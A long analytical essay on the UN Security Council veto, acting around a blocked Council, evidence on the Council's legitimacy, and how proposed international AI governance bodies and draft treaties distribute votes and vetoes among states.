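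Defenders of the veto say it is meant to stop some decisions. In *The basis of the veto power in the UN Security Council*, published by Spain's Institute for Strategic Studies, Pérez Gil (2026) argues that the veto recognises the power that the permanent members have anyway. States act in their own interests, great powers most of all when their security is at stake, so China or Russia would not submit to coercive measures just because a majority had voted for them. A Council that could order such measures against them could therefore start a war between nuclear powers. Pérez Gil credits the veto with preventing such a war for eighty-one years and predicts that its loss would begin "the next decisive confrontation".

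This argument is partly persuasive. If the Council had been able to order military action against Russia in 2022, its members would have had to choose between fighting a nuclear power and letting the order fail. Acheson made a similar point about atomic sanctions in 1946. Binding economic sanctions would have been less dangerous, but they might have driven Russia out of the UN.

The historical claim is much harder to support. The permanent members have also had nuclear weapons for most of this period, and Pérez Gil says that those weapons deter war between great powers. It is impossible to tell from the absence of such a war whether the veto or the weapons prevented it. A majority would also have been unlikely to vote for a war that its own soldiers would have had to fight. Pérez Gil is wrong to claim that nobody has proposed abolishing the veto when the permanent members were the aggressors,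 because several states called for abolition in General Assembly debates after Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

The veto also does not stop a permanent member from starting a war. Russia invaded Ukraine and the United States attacked Iran knowing that the Council could not order them to stop. If this protection makes attacking less risky, it may cause some wars as well as prevent others.

Security Council Report describes a more modest benefit, comparing the veto to a safety valve. A permanent member can block what it regards as overreach by the others, including against its allies, before a disagreement turns into a conflict. Russian forces were fighting in Syria from 2015, so authorising force against the Syrian government could have led to a clash with Russia. Bahrain's first Hormuz draft could have widened the war with Iran, although the United States was already fighting without the Council's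 authority.

These arguments justify a veto over force, and perhaps over sanctions severe enough to provoke a permanent member. They do little to justify a veto over membership applications, border crossings for aid or panels of experts, none of which threatens a nuclear power with attack. Most of the smaller states at San Francisco were willing to accept a veto over force and sanctions, but they opposed the wider veto that Russia later used against the aid convoys in Syria.

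## Korea, Kosovo, Iraq and the 2022 debate rule: acting around a blocked Council, and its legitimacy

### Taking a blocked question to the Assembly

In June 1950 the Security Council recommended that UN members help South Korea repel an invasion from the North. The Soviet Union was boycotting the Council because the government in Taipei held China's seat, so it could not veto the recommendation. Its delegate returned in August and began to veto further resolutions on the war. The United States then turned to the General Assembly, where it had a large majority, and on 3 November the Assembly adopted resolution 377 (V), known as Uniting for Peace.

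Under this resolution, the Assembly takes up a threat to peace at once if disagreement among the permanent members has kept the Council from acting. It may recommend collective measures, including armed force after a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. Nine members of the Council (seven before the 1965 enlargement) can refer a matter to the Assembly. The referral counts as procedural, so no permanent member can veto it. The Assembly can also call an emergency special session itself by a majority vote, but the session's recommendations need two thirds of those voting.

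Lawyers disagree about how far the Assembly may go in recommending force. According to Security Council Report, the Assembly has recommended force through this procedure only once, in February 1951, when it called on states to assist the UN action in Korea. Even then, it may only have confirmed what the Council had decided during the Soviet boycott.

The procedure probably had its greatest effect in 1956. Britain and France, which were attacking Egypt together with Israel, vetoed draft Council resolutions calling for an end to the fighting. The Council referred the matter to the Assembly over their objections. Within a week the Assembly had called for a ceasefire and begun to set up the UN's first armed peacekeeping force. Britain and France withdrew, though American financial pressure on Britain mattered at least as much as the Assembly's vote.

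The Council has referred eight matters in this way, and the Assembly has invoked the procedure five times on its own initiative. The Council made no referrals between 1982 and February 2022, when it sent the invasion of Ukraine to the Assembly two days after Russia's veto. The Assembly deplored the invasion on 2 March. In November it recommended a register of the damage Russia had caused. Six months later the Council of Europe, a separate organisation of European states, created one in The Hague.

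For Gaza, the Assembly reopened an emergency session that had begun in 1997 over Israeli actions in the occupied territories. In May 2024, a few weeks after the United States vetoed full UN membership for Palestine, the Assembly used its own authority to give the Palestinian delegation extra rights in Assembly meetings. That December it demanded an immediate and permanent ceasefire, but a ceasefire depended on the parties to the war, and the fighting continued.

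The legal scholar Larry D. Johnson, cited by Security Council Report, thinks the Assembly no longer needs Uniting for Peace. In 1950 the Assembly met for only part of the year, and the Charter barred it from making recommendations on disputes the Council was handling. It now meets all year and in practice takes up such disputes anyway. In December 2016 it used its ordinary powers to create a body that collects evidence of crimes in Syria, two and a half years after Russia and China vetoed a referral to the International Criminal Court. Gaston's *Beyond the Veto* argues that the Assembly also has precedents for responding to the loss of the UN mission in Western Sahara, whose mandate expired after Russia's veto in October 2026.

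### Kosovo, 1999

In 1998 Yugoslav and Serbian forces fought ethnic Albanian separatists in Kosovo, then a Serbian province, and drove hundreds of thousands of people from their homes. The Council demanded a ceasefire under Chapter VII but did not authorise force, and Russia made clear that it would veto any attempt to do so. NATO governments never submitted a draft resolution to authorise force, nor did they ask the General Assembly to recommend it, which would have needed a two-thirds majority. On 24 March 1999 NATO began a bombing campaign that lasted 78 days.

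Two days into the campaign, the Council voted on a Russian draft resolution that demanded an end to the bombing. Only Russia, China and Namibia voted for it, and the other twelve members voted against. NATO's defenders treated the result as a kind of approval. The vote showed that most of the Council was unwilling to condemn the war, but it did not authorise the war. The United States, Britain and France could have vetoed the draft in any case.

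On 10 June, after Yugoslavia had agreed to withdraw its forces, the Council voted 14 to none, with China abstaining, to authorise an international force and a UN administration in Kosovo. The resolution did not retrospectively approve the bombing. An independent commission set up on Sweden's initiative concluded in 2000 that the war had been "illegal but legitimate".

### Iraq, 2003

In November 2002 the Council unanimously gave Iraq a "final opportunity" to disarm and warned of "serious consequences". In February 2003 the United States, Britain and Spain proposed a second resolution declaring that Iraq had missed this opportunity. On 10 March the French president, Jacques Chirac, said that France would vote no whatever the circumstances. The sponsors abandoned the resolution on 17 March without asking for a vote, and the invasion began three days later.

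The draft would probably have fallen short of nine votes even if France, which the British government blamed, had promised to abstain. The sponsors were sure of only four, their own three and Bulgaria's, and had not won over the six undecided elected members: Angola, Cameroon, Chile, Guinea, Mexico and Pakistan. The United States and Britain then argued that earlier resolutions, going back to 1990, already allowed them to use force. Most international lawyers rejected this argument, and Secretary-General Kofi Annan called the invasion illegal in 2004.

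Going to war without the Council's authorisation may have made it harder to get practical help from other states. Matsumura and Tago (2019), in *Negative surprise in UN Security Council authorization*, point to Turkey, which let the American-led coalition use its territory against Iraq in 1991, when the Council had authorised the war, but refused in 2003. The two wars differed in other ways too, so the comparison is weak evidence at most.

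In both Kosovo and Iraq, the threat of a veto kept a draft resolution from being put to a vote but did not prevent the war. The states that went to war without the Council still returned to it afterwards. In May 2003 the United States and Britain obtained a resolution that recognised them as occupying powers and lifted most of the sanctions on Iraq. They needed it to sell Iraqi oil lawfully, and only the Council could end its own sanctions.

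### Promises to hold back the veto

The Kosovo war also prompted a series of attempts to restrain the veto without amending the Charter. Late in 1999, planners in the French foreign ministry began considering how permanent members might limit its use in humanitarian crises. Two years later, an international commission set up by Canada proposed that permanent members should not veto military intervention to protect people if a majority supported it and their own "vital state interests" were not involved. Each permanent member would presumably have judged for itself which interests were vital. At their 2005 summit, world leaders accepted a general responsibility to protect populations from atrocities, but their declaration did not mention the veto, reportedly because China, Russia and the United States objected.

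In May 2012 five small states, Costa Rica, Jordan, Liechtenstein, Singapore and Switzerland, presented a draft resolution to the Assembly. It asked permanent members to explain every veto in writing and not to veto action against genocide, war crimes or crimes against humanity. The UN's chief lawyer, Patricia O'Brien, advised that adoption would take two thirds of all UN members, not a simple majority, in view of the Assembly's earlier decisions on Council reform. Resolution 53/30 had set that threshold in 1998 for decisions on enlarging the Council, which the draft did not propose. The sponsors withdrew the draft after the permanent members opposed it strongly and some other states feared that it would distract from enlargement.

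A larger group of 27 states took over the work and launched the Code of Conduct in 2015, the same year as the declaration by France and Mexico. States that sign the Code promise not to vote against "credible" drafts on atrocities, whether they are permanent or elected members of the Council, while the French and Mexican declaration covers only permanent members. Britain made the word "credible" a condition of signing. Neither text settles who decides when the promise applies. France has suggested that the Secretary-General could identify mass atrocities, independently or at the request of the UN human rights chief or about fifty states.

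The table shows the debate rule that the Assembly adopted in 2022 and the numbers of supporters as of April 2026, which come from Security Council Report's *In Hindsight* (2026).

| Initiative | What it asks for | Support | Permanent members in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small states' draft, 2012 | Written explanations, and no vetoes on action against atrocities | Withdrawn | None |
| French and Mexican declaration, 2015 | No vetoes by permanent members in cases of mass atrocity | 107 states | France |
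| Code of Conduct, 2015 | No votes by any Council member against credible drafts on atrocities | 130 states and two observers | France, United Kingdom |
| Resolution 76/262, 2022 | An Assembly debate after each veto | Adopted by consensus, with 83 sponsors | France, United Kingdom, United States |

### The debate rule of 2022

Liechtenstein led the group behind resolution 76/262, which the General Assembly adopted on 26 April 2022. The Assembly's president must convene a debate within ten working days of any veto, unless an emergency special session is already dealing with the same situation. The resolution invites the Council to send a report beforehand and lets the state that cast the veto speak first. That state does not have to explain its veto, but through 2025 every permanent member that had cast one chose to speak.

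Sponsoring the resolution gave three permanent members a way to draw attention to Russia's veto, two months after the invasion of Ukraine. Britain and France gave up little because they no longer used their own vetoes. The United States also had less to lose than it might seem, because many of its vetoes protect Israel, and the Assembly could already reopen its emergency session on the Palestinian territories.

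The Assembly held 13 of these debates by the end of 2025. Nine followed Russian vetoes, two of them cast jointly with China, and four followed American ones. *L'Assemblée générale de l'ONU se penche sur le veto russe* (Moutawakil, 2026) counts 15 uses of the rule before the debate of 10 November 2026 on Western Sahara. A Moroccan newspaper article, republished by allAfrica as *L'Assemblée générale se réunit mardi pour discuter du recours au veto* (2026), insisted that this debate concerned only Russia's veto and not the territory, which Morocco claims. The rule does not make that distinction, since it calls for a debate "on the situation as to which the veto was cast".

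After a debate, the Assembly can adopt its own resolution but does not have to. Some experts have proposed a standing group to prepare a resolution after each veto. In September 2025 the Assembly asked its president to include recommendations for action in the summaries of these debates.

Supporters of veto restraint are also trying to make it a legal duty. On 27 March 2026 Liechtenstein and 13 other states circulated a draft Assembly resolution that would define a "party to a dispute", to clarify when a Council member must abstain. The legal scholar Jennifer Trahan argues that a veto that blocks action against atrocities can itself violate international law, and that the Assembly could ask the International Court of Justice for an opinion. Slovenia's president urged the Assembly to do so in September 2025. Sceptics reply that the drafters of the 2005 summit declaration took care not to create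 a legal duty for the Council to stop atrocities.

### Whether any of this changed a vote

There is little evidence that it did. The only permanent members that made the 2015 promises had stopped using the veto long before, and the other three have cast every veto since.

Vetoes have also become more common since the debate rule took effect. They stopped 20 drafts and amendments from 2015 to 2021, or just under three a year, and another 20 between the start of 2023 and November 2026, or about five a year. The wars in Gaza and Ukraine gave the permanent members more to disagree about, so the rule may still have prevented some vetoes, but any such effect has been too small to show in the totals.

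Individual cases are no more conclusive. In July 2022 Russia agreed to extend aid deliveries to Syria by six months after vetoing a one-year extension, but this was nine days before the Assembly's debate, so only the prospect of the debate could have influenced it. In February 2024 the United States vetoed a draft calling for a ceasefire in Gaza, and the ten elected members used the Assembly's debate on 4 March to make their first joint statement there. Three weeks later the United States abstained and let a ceasefire resolution pass. By then, however, the American government was also at odds with Israel over the conduct of the war, and it resumed vetoing ceasefire drafts that November.

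The debates have at least ended what Costa Rica's delegate called the Council's "monologue". Permanent members now have to decide whether to defend each veto in front of the whole UN membership. Whether this matters to them depends on how much they value the Council's reputation.

### Why governments want the Council's approval

NATO and the United States showed that powerful states can fight without the Council's permission, but governments still spend months seeking it. Binder and Heupel (2015), in *The Legitimacy of the UN Security Council*, summarise two rival explanations for why they do.

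The political scientist Ian Hurd thinks governments want the Council's approval because others regard the Council as legitimate, meaning that its decisions deserve respect even from those who dislike them. Governments therefore "associate themselves with the Council" to make their own actions look rightful. States compete for its approval as a scarce symbol, which keeps its value only as long as enough of them believe in it.

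Erik Voeten describes the Council as an "elite pact", an arrangement that helps governments agree on which uses of power they should resist. It can serve this purpose even if nobody admires it. A single government can do little to oppose an American war, and others may not join if it tries. If all of them treat the Council's approval as the limit, they can jointly oppose a war that lacks it, which gives the United States a reason to stay within the limit.

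If Hurd is right, a veto that most states consider unfair weakens the Council's authority and makes its approval less valuable. On Voeten's account, the veto may be part of what makes approval useful, because a resolution shows that no great power is prepared to block it. Turkey's refusal in 2003 fits both explanations. Kosovo fits Voeten's less well, because NATO acted without the Council's approval and met little organised resistance outside Yugoslavia.

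Legitimacy also has a practical use. As Binder and Heupel point out in another paper, the Council cannot enforce its decisions itself and depends on UN members to supply troops and apply sanctions.

### What governments say about the Council

Binder and Heupel measured how legitimate governments consider the Council by coding speeches from seven General Assembly debates on its annual reports, one from every third year between 1991 and 2009. An average of 43 states took part in each debate, and 117 spoke in at least one. Of the 1,531 statements that praised or criticised the Council, 1,123 (73%) were negative.

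| Subject of the criticism | Share of negative statements |
|---|---|
| Procedures | 65% |
| – lack of transparency | 20% |
| – limited participation | 19% |
| – lack of accountability | 16% |
| – dominance by the great powers, including the veto | 10% |
| Performance | 24% |
| Exceeding its legal powers | 11% |

Governments complained about secrecy twice as often as about great-power dominance. The veto may have contributed to other complaints, such as those about participation, but it was not the main subject. Democracies, richer states and Council members were less critical, while states under Council sanctions or with a robust peacekeeping force on their territory were more critical.

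Binder and Heupel conclude that the Council has a legitimacy deficit but is not in a full crisis. They think this challenges Hurd, because it is unclear why states would seek approval from a body they consider flawed. That seems too strong. A government can complain about how the Council works because the Council's decisions matter, and many of the critics want to join it. The objection to Voeten, that governments hardly ever praised the Council for restraining great powers, is also weak, since states can use a shared limit without publicly praising it.

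The setting probably affected the results too. A debate on an annual report invites complaints about procedure, and diplomats are more likely to use it to criticize than to praise. The share of positive statements was highest in 2003, at 36%, a few months after the invasion of Iraq, and lowest in 2006, at 19%. Almost no statements in the speeches credit the Council for refusing to endorse the war, so there is little evidence that this refusal explains the 2003 peak. The data also end before the vetoes on Syria, Ukraine and Gaza.

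Frederking and Patane (2017), in *Legitimacy and the UN Security Council Agenda*, instead judge the Council by which conflicts it takes up. They counted its meetings and resolutions on 40 conflicts between 1991 and 2013 to see whether it dealt with the most serious ones or followed the interests of the permanent members. They found support for its legitimacy. But a count of meetings cannot show whether the Council achieved anything, since it can meet often about a war while vetoes prevent it from acting.

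### How a veto affects support for a war

Survey experiments test the value of approval more directly by telling randomly chosen groups of people different stories about the same war. The political scientist Atsushi Tago has run several in Japan, whose public is generally wary of military force. *Ignore the vetoes and forget about coalitions of the willing* (Tago 2015) describes two scenarios. In one, the United States wants to stop a Middle Eastern dictator's mass killings, and in the other it wants to fight piracy.

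Tago and Ikeda (2013), in *An 'A' for Effort*, gave these scenarios to about 2,000 people and varied what happened in the Council. Respondents rated their support for American military action from 1 to 4. In the piracy scenario, average support was 2.67 after unanimous approval, 2.59 after a Russian and Chinese veto, and 2.25 after the United States withdrew its draft. In the scenario about the dictator, the corresponding averages were 2.39, 2.39 and 2.13. A veto made no clear difference to support, while a withdrawn draft lowered it by about a third of a point.

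Respondents rated the piracy operation as less legally legitimate after a veto than after approval (an average of 2.03 versus 2.63), but they supported it about as much in both cases. This resembles the Swedish-backed commission's verdict on Kosovo.

Matsumura and Tago then tested whether it matters who casts the veto. They gave 2,149 people the scenario about the dictator in September 2014, and gave 1,257 people a shorter version of the experiment in January 2018. The table shows the percentage who approved of American military action.

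| What happened in the Council | 2014 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| All members approved | 52% | 63% |
| Russia vetoed | 51% | Not tested |
| China vetoed | 48% | Not tested |
| Britain vetoed | 41% | Not tested |
| France vetoed | 38% | 45% |
| The United States withdrew its draft | 36% | 35% |

Most of the 2014 groups had just over 300 people, so a difference of less than about eight points could easily be due to chance. Russian and Chinese vetoes therefore had no clear effect, while a French veto cut support by 14 points in 2014 and 18 in 2018. Matsumura and Tago argue that people expect Russia and China to oppose the United States and so learn nothing from their vetoes, but take opposition from an ally as a sign that something is wrong with the plan. A French veto made respondents doubt that the war was legal, legitimate or in the interest of anyone but the United States, but it did not change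 how costly or bloody they expected the war to be.

In 2003 the United States faced a threatened French veto and withdrew its draft resolution, the two outcomes that drew the least support in the experiments. The results suggest that this would have reduced support for it abroad, but they cannot show by how much, because the respondents were Japanese internet users reading about an imaginary war. Americans may react differently, since experiments in the United States have found that a unanimous endorsement raises support far more than approval by a divided Council.

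### Whether people object to the veto, its holders or the results

The Japanese experiments measured support for a war rather than for the voting rule. The best evidence on the rule comes from *Public opinion on institutional designs for the United Nations*, by Ghassim, Koenig-Archibugi and Cabrera. In 2019 they surveyed 7,610 people in Argentina, China, India, Russia, Spain and the United States, and asked them to choose between imaginary versions of the UN that differed in nine features, including who held a veto.

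*Global citizens want a stronger and more democratic United Nations*, published in Good Authority, reports that respondents on average did not favour abolishing the veto. People in China, Russia and the United States, whose governments have a veto, tended to support the present arrangement. People in Argentina, India and Spain disliked it. Both groups favoured giving vetoes to other major countries.

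This suggests that many people object more to who holds the veto than to the veto itself. But their choices between hypothetical versions of the UN do not show whether they would accept a Council that found it harder to act because it had more vetoes.

*Legitimacy Politics* (2023) describes a survey in Germany, the Philippines, South Africa and the United States about seven international organisations, including the Council. Information about what these organisations achieve changed how legitimate people thought they were, and so did information about how they make decisions. The finding covers all seven organisations together, so it is not specific to the veto.

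International polls collected by the Council on Foreign Relations also found strong support for letting the Security Council override a permanent member's veto if all the other members agreed. That rule would have let it override the American veto on Gaza in September 2025.

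## AI bodies and draft treaties: who gets a seat and who can block

The international AI bodies that governments have created advise, train and coordinate. None of those described here gives any state a veto or can order a government to stop an AI project. The Security Council could give such an order, subject to the veto, but AI is only one of many subjects it has discussed. The proposed bodies that could restrict AI development would divide control much less equally.

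### The UN's panel, its dialogue and the Security Council

In August 2025 the General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325, which created two bodies. One is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 experts serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. They report every year on the evidence about AI but do not tell governments what to do. The Secretary-General chooses the candidates after an open call, and the Assembly appoints them. No more than two may have the same nationality, a limit that also applies to the United States and China. The Assembly appointed the first 40 in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, but the United States had only one vote and could not block the appointments.

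The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting open to every UN member, first held in July 2026. Its co-chairs produce a non-binding summary of the discussion. In August, the international law professor Magliveras (2026) wrote that the Dialogue could not produce binding rules and that nobody at the UN was discussing a treaty to regulate AI.

On 23 November, Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). His term ends on 31 December, so his successor will have to pursue it.

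If the Security Council decided that some use of AI threatened the peace, it could already give every UN member binding orders under Chapter VII. It held its first formal meeting on AI in July 2023, under a British presidency, and returned to the subject in December 2024 and September 2025. None of these meetings led to a resolution. In 2023 Russia questioned whether the Council should discuss AI, and in 2025 the American delegate rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI. A Council limit on advanced AI would mainly restrict the United States and China, and either could veto it.

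Smaller groups have made promises outside the UN. On 9 November 2026 six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate". According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026), the text sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, and the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Companies rarely sign diplomatic declarations, but including them makes sense here because they own most of the technology.

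### China's organisation: one state, one vote

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in 2025, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*. Twenty-nine states signed its treaty, which includes a voting rule, in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. The United States has not signed. Caixin Global (2026) describes the organization as independent of the UN system and names Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and Ethiopia among the founders.

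By November the organisation had 38 founding members, according to Guo Jiakun, a spokesman for China's foreign ministry. China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November (Xinhua, *China passes law against cross-border corruption*, 2026), making China the first state to do so. The agreement takes effect after three ratifications.

Membership is open to all states, and every member sits on the Council, which makes the decisions. Under the procedure Magliveras describes, two thirds of the members must attend. They look for consensus first, and if they can't reach it "after every effort has been exhausted", two thirds of those present and voting can decide. If all 38 founders voted, 26 could adopt a decision and 13 could block one. At the minimum attendance of 26, 18 votes would be enough to adopt one.

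Magliveras worries that very few states might take decisions in the early days. He calculates that 13 of the 29 original signatories could carry a decision, but the correct figure is 14, because the smallest quorum would be 20 and two thirds of 20 rounds up to 14. He also warns that if only three states had ratified, two could meet and one could decide. That could happen only if the other abstained, since one vote out of two is less than two thirds.

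By one measure, the organisation's rule is harder to satisfy than the Security Council's. If each of the 38 members voted yes or no by tossing a coin, a proposal would pass 1.7% of the time, compared with 2.6% on the Council, though the figure is low partly because coin tosses in a large group rarely produce a two-thirds majority. The main difference is that no member can block a proposal alone. China has one vote and would need twelve other members to join it in voting no.

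China will have other kinds of influence, because it founded the organisation and hosts its headquarters. The Council may accept money from governments, companies and individuals as well as members' regular contributions, so a rich supporter could pay for the projects it prefers. But China gives up little at present by accepting an equal vote, because the organisation deals only with civilian AI and its listed functions include training, matching suppliers with users, and aligning technical standards. Magliveras thinks the organisation might one day issue binding principles. If it did, China would have much more reason to care about being outvoted.

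### Who has the computing power

A body that limited advanced AI would need the cooperation of the states and firms with the most computing power. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) measured how that power was distributed, using a dataset of about 500 machines compiled with Epoch AI, a research organisation. In March 2025 the United States had about 75% of the computing performance in the dataset and China about 15%. Britain, Germany and Japan, long important in supercomputing, had only small shares.

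Companies owned about 40% of the computing power in 2019 and about 80% in 2025, so a government that wanted to commit its country's computing power to an international agreement would have to regulate private firms.

These shares are rough. The dataset covered only an estimated 10 to 20% of the world's AI supercomputing performance, and Chinese owners in particular disclose little. It counted machines by location, although a firm in one country may own or rent machines in another. The figures are also more than a year and a half old, and the performance of the leading machines had been doubling about every nine months.

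Two of the five permanent members of the Security Council thus had about nine tenths of the measured computing performance. However, a ranking by computing power alone would miss states that have little of it but control things the others need. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of those chips.

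### A council of two

The most detailed plan for a body with real power comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit. Its researchers think that superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, would probably cause human extinction if built with current methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) offers a treaty of fifteen articles as an example for governments to negotiate from.

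The treaty would ban any training run that used more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, slightly fewer than developers used for leading models in 2025. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval. States would also have to declare any chip cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 processors, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, and allow it to be monitored.

Article III of the draft treaty gives the main decisions to an Executive Council that "initially consists of" the United States and China. The Council would set policy, approve the budget and appoint a Director-General to head a technical body, which would run the inspections and propose changes to the limits. The Council's "proactive" decisions need consensus, and each member can also veto the technical body's decisions.

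| Article | Decision | Who must agree | If the United States or China refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| III | Policy, budget, choice of Director-General | All Council members | No decision |
| III | Emergency change to a training limit | The Director-General for 30 days, then the Council | The change lapses |
| IV | Training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations | American and Chinese inspectors | The run cannot start |
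| VI | Transfer of chip-making equipment between members | All Council members | No transfer |
| X | Inspection of a suspected site | All Council members | No inspection |
| XII | Force against a suspected violator | Nobody but the state using it | The attack can go ahead |
| XIV | Amendment of the treaty | All Council members | No amendment |

Scher and colleagues say their Council "emulates" the Board of Governors of the International Atomic Energy Agency. The resemblance is slight, since no state has a veto on that Board. Their Council requires every member to agree, which makes it more like the Council of the League of Nations.

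The treaty's Council would start with only the United States and China because no agreement could work without them, and because the treaty can keep up with the technology more quickly if fewer states have to approve changes. Its members would also pay the Council's regular budget. In Koremenos and colleagues' terms, this gives control to the states whose contribution is indispensable.

If either government refuses a change, the treaty's existing rules stay in place. This protects a ban from pressure to weaken it, but it also lets either government stop the limits from becoming stricter. For example, if the Director-General lowered a training limit after a dangerous discovery, the change would expire after 30 days unless the Council approved it. Russia similarly closed Syria's border crossings to UN aid by blocking the renewal of an authorization that was due to expire.

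### How other states could join the Council

Any state could sign the treaty, but only the Council's members would govern it. Scher and colleagues expect that other states with "significant power or specific leverage over AI development" may join the Council later. They leave the choice of new members to negotiation and set no test based on computing power, money or technical rank.

The treaty has no separate procedure for admitting a new Council member. Article XIV treats any fundamental change to the governance structure as an amendment, and amendments need the Council's consensus. The United States or China could therefore keep out any candidate, and each could block its own removal.

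Every newcomer would also get a veto. If each member independently approved 90% of proposals, a Council of two would adopt 81% of them and a Council of five only 59%. So the present members would have a reason to keep the Council small even if they had no objection to the candidates.

A new member would still have less power than the first two. Article IV requires approval from inspectors "representing the U.S. and the PRC" before a monitored training run can start in any country. Under Article IX, the same two governments interview AI researchers, and under Article X, both receive all the information the technical body collects. These articles name the two countries, as Article 23 of the UN Charter names the five permanent members. If India joined the Council, it could veto the budget but not a training run in California, unless the Council also amended Article IV.

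Other parties could join the Council's discussions if invited. They could also send it recommendations, which it "is not obligated to adopt". Taiwan would have even less formal standing, although it makes most of the world's AI chips. Scher and colleagues suggest that it follow the rules through a special arrangement, as it does with atomic inspections. This avoids reopening the question of who represents China, but gives no vote to the state with perhaps the most important factories.

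### Inspections and force

Suppose American intelligence found signs of a secret training centre in China. Under Article X the United States could ask for a "challenge inspection", but the Council would have to approve it by consensus, so China could block it. Even after approval, China would have a say in choosing the inspectors. The treaty does not require an accused member to abstain. On this point it protects the accused more than the Yalta formula, which at least took away a party's vote on the peaceful settlement of its own dispute.

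Scher and colleagues say they modelled this procedure on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but the convention's rule is nearly the opposite. One member can demand an inspection, and it goes ahead unless three quarters of the 41-member executive council vote within 12 hours to stop it. Neither the accused state nor the accuser may vote, so under a similar rule a Council of two would have nobody left to vote.

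The treaty relies on other ways of catching violations. Both governments would station inspectors at declared sites, use their own satellites and spies, and protect whistleblowers. Refusing an inspection would also suggest a violation, though it would not prove one. These methods might reveal a large data centre, but they are less likely to reveal a small research team.

The same problem arises with punishment. Article XI lets the Council order a violator to accept more monitoring or give up hardware, and call for sanctions. The draft does not define a "proactive" decision. If finding a violation counts as one, the accused Council member could block the finding.

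Article XII avoids this difficulty by requiring no vote before a party uses force. Any party with credible evidence that somebody is trying to build superintelligence could sabotage the project, seize its chips or bomb its data centre as a last resort. The other parties would promise not to retaliate. Afterwards the Council would review whether the attack was necessary and proportionate, but if the attacker sat on the Council, it could presumably block a finding against itself.

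Baruch wanted to ensure that no veto could protect a violator, and Article XII achieves this. But it also means no vote could restrain a government that was mistaken about the evidence or used it as a pretext. The article forbids using such actions for annexation or regime change, but the attacking state would be the first to judge its own case. The treaty also could not make an attack lawful if the UN Charter prohibited it, because Charter obligations prevail over other treaties. Scher and colleagues appeal to the right of self-defence, but many lawyers accept that right only against an armed attack that has begun or is about to begin, and a training run would be hard to describe that way.

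Acheson's 1946 objection also applies here. The United States might bomb a data centre in a small country without starting a world war, but it could hardly expect to do so in China, whatever China had promised in a treaty.

### Rewriting the treaty and leaving it

Article XIV favours the leading states more than the UN Charter does. The permanent members of the Security Council can block a Charter amendment, but they cannot adopt one without two thirds of the UN's members. The Executive Council could amend the treaty alone. It would have to circulate its proposal and explain it to all the parties, but the amendment would take effect as soon as the Council's members agreed.

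| | UN Charter | Draft AI agreement |
|---|---|---|
| States that can each block an amendment | Five | Two at first |
| Agreement needed from other states | Two thirds of all members in total, now 129 of 193 | None |
| Review conference | Only if the Assembly and Council call one | Every three years |

Scher and colleagues say in their commentary that amendments "require substantial support from the parties", but their treaty text does not require it. Two governments could change the obligations of perhaps 190 others, and the conferences every three years could only assess how the treaty was working.

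A dissatisfied state could leave only after giving a year's notice and, during that year, giving up its larger chip clusters and advanced chip-making equipment or making them unusable. After leaving, it would remain open to attack under Article XII if it tried to build dangerous AI. Scher and colleagues set these conditions because a state could otherwise join, obtain chips and then race ahead outside the treaty. The conditions also take away the main protection that smaller states usually have against a treaty they cannot amend. At San Francisco, the great powers at least conceded that a state might leave the UN if an amendment it wanted failed for lack of ratification.

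The research institute's plan also needs the support of Washington and Beijing, which Scher and colleagues acknowledge it does not currently have. They describe a possible path that starts with joint declarations and hotlines. The formal Council comes only at the fourth of six stages, so the two governments could first test whether they can verify each other's promises.

### Control through chips or through shares

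*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes an arrangement modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Governments would regulate large training runs at home. An International AI Agency would promote access to AI, develop common safeguards and check that states applied them. A separate Secure Chips Agreement would bar exports of the most advanced chips to any state whose regulation the agency had not certified.

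Certification would then matter more than any vote to punish. A state that failed the agency's checks would lose its supply without a resolution against it, and it would have few other places to buy. Belfield notes that many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies, while the nuclear goods under export control each have between 6 and 59 manufacturers. The threat of losing supply would work best against states that import chips. It would have little effect on the countries that control the supply, and its effect on China would shrink as China's own chip industry grows.

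Who sets the safeguards would therefore matter a great deal. Belfield suggests that the agency could grow out of a network of government AI safety institutes, which in 2024 included those of the United States, Britain, Japan, Canada and several other allies, but not China. If those governments wrote the certification rules, they would have an advantage over later members even without a veto. A board modelled on the atomic agency's could partly correct this advantage by giving each region a seat and electing the rest, but the most advanced states would still keep their seats by technical rank.

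*Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (MacAskill and Hadshar, 2025) suggests a different precedent for a joint project to build advanced AI. Intelsat, founded in 1964 to run communications satellites, gave each member votes in proportion to its investment. The United States began with 61% of the votes, but on important questions the votes in favour had to exceed the largest member's by at least 12.5 percentage points. The United States could therefore block these decisions but could not take them alone.

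A new agreement, in force from 1973, tied each member's investment to its use of the satellites and capped any one member at 40% of the votes. Important decisions needed either four governors with two thirds of the votes, or all but three of the governors, regardless of their share of the votes. The United States now needed three other governors to join it in blocking a proposal. As other countries used the system more, the American share fell to less than a third by the early 1980s, without any amendment to the agreement.

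## Whether compute-rich states should receive lasting privileges

Scher and colleagues would give the United States and China vetoes by name, with no end date. Intelsat's rules, by contrast, let the American share of the votes shrink as other countries used more of the system. Governments that want a body able to restrict advanced AI will have to choose one of these approaches or a compromise between them, at a time when two states hold about four fifths of the world's AI computing power.

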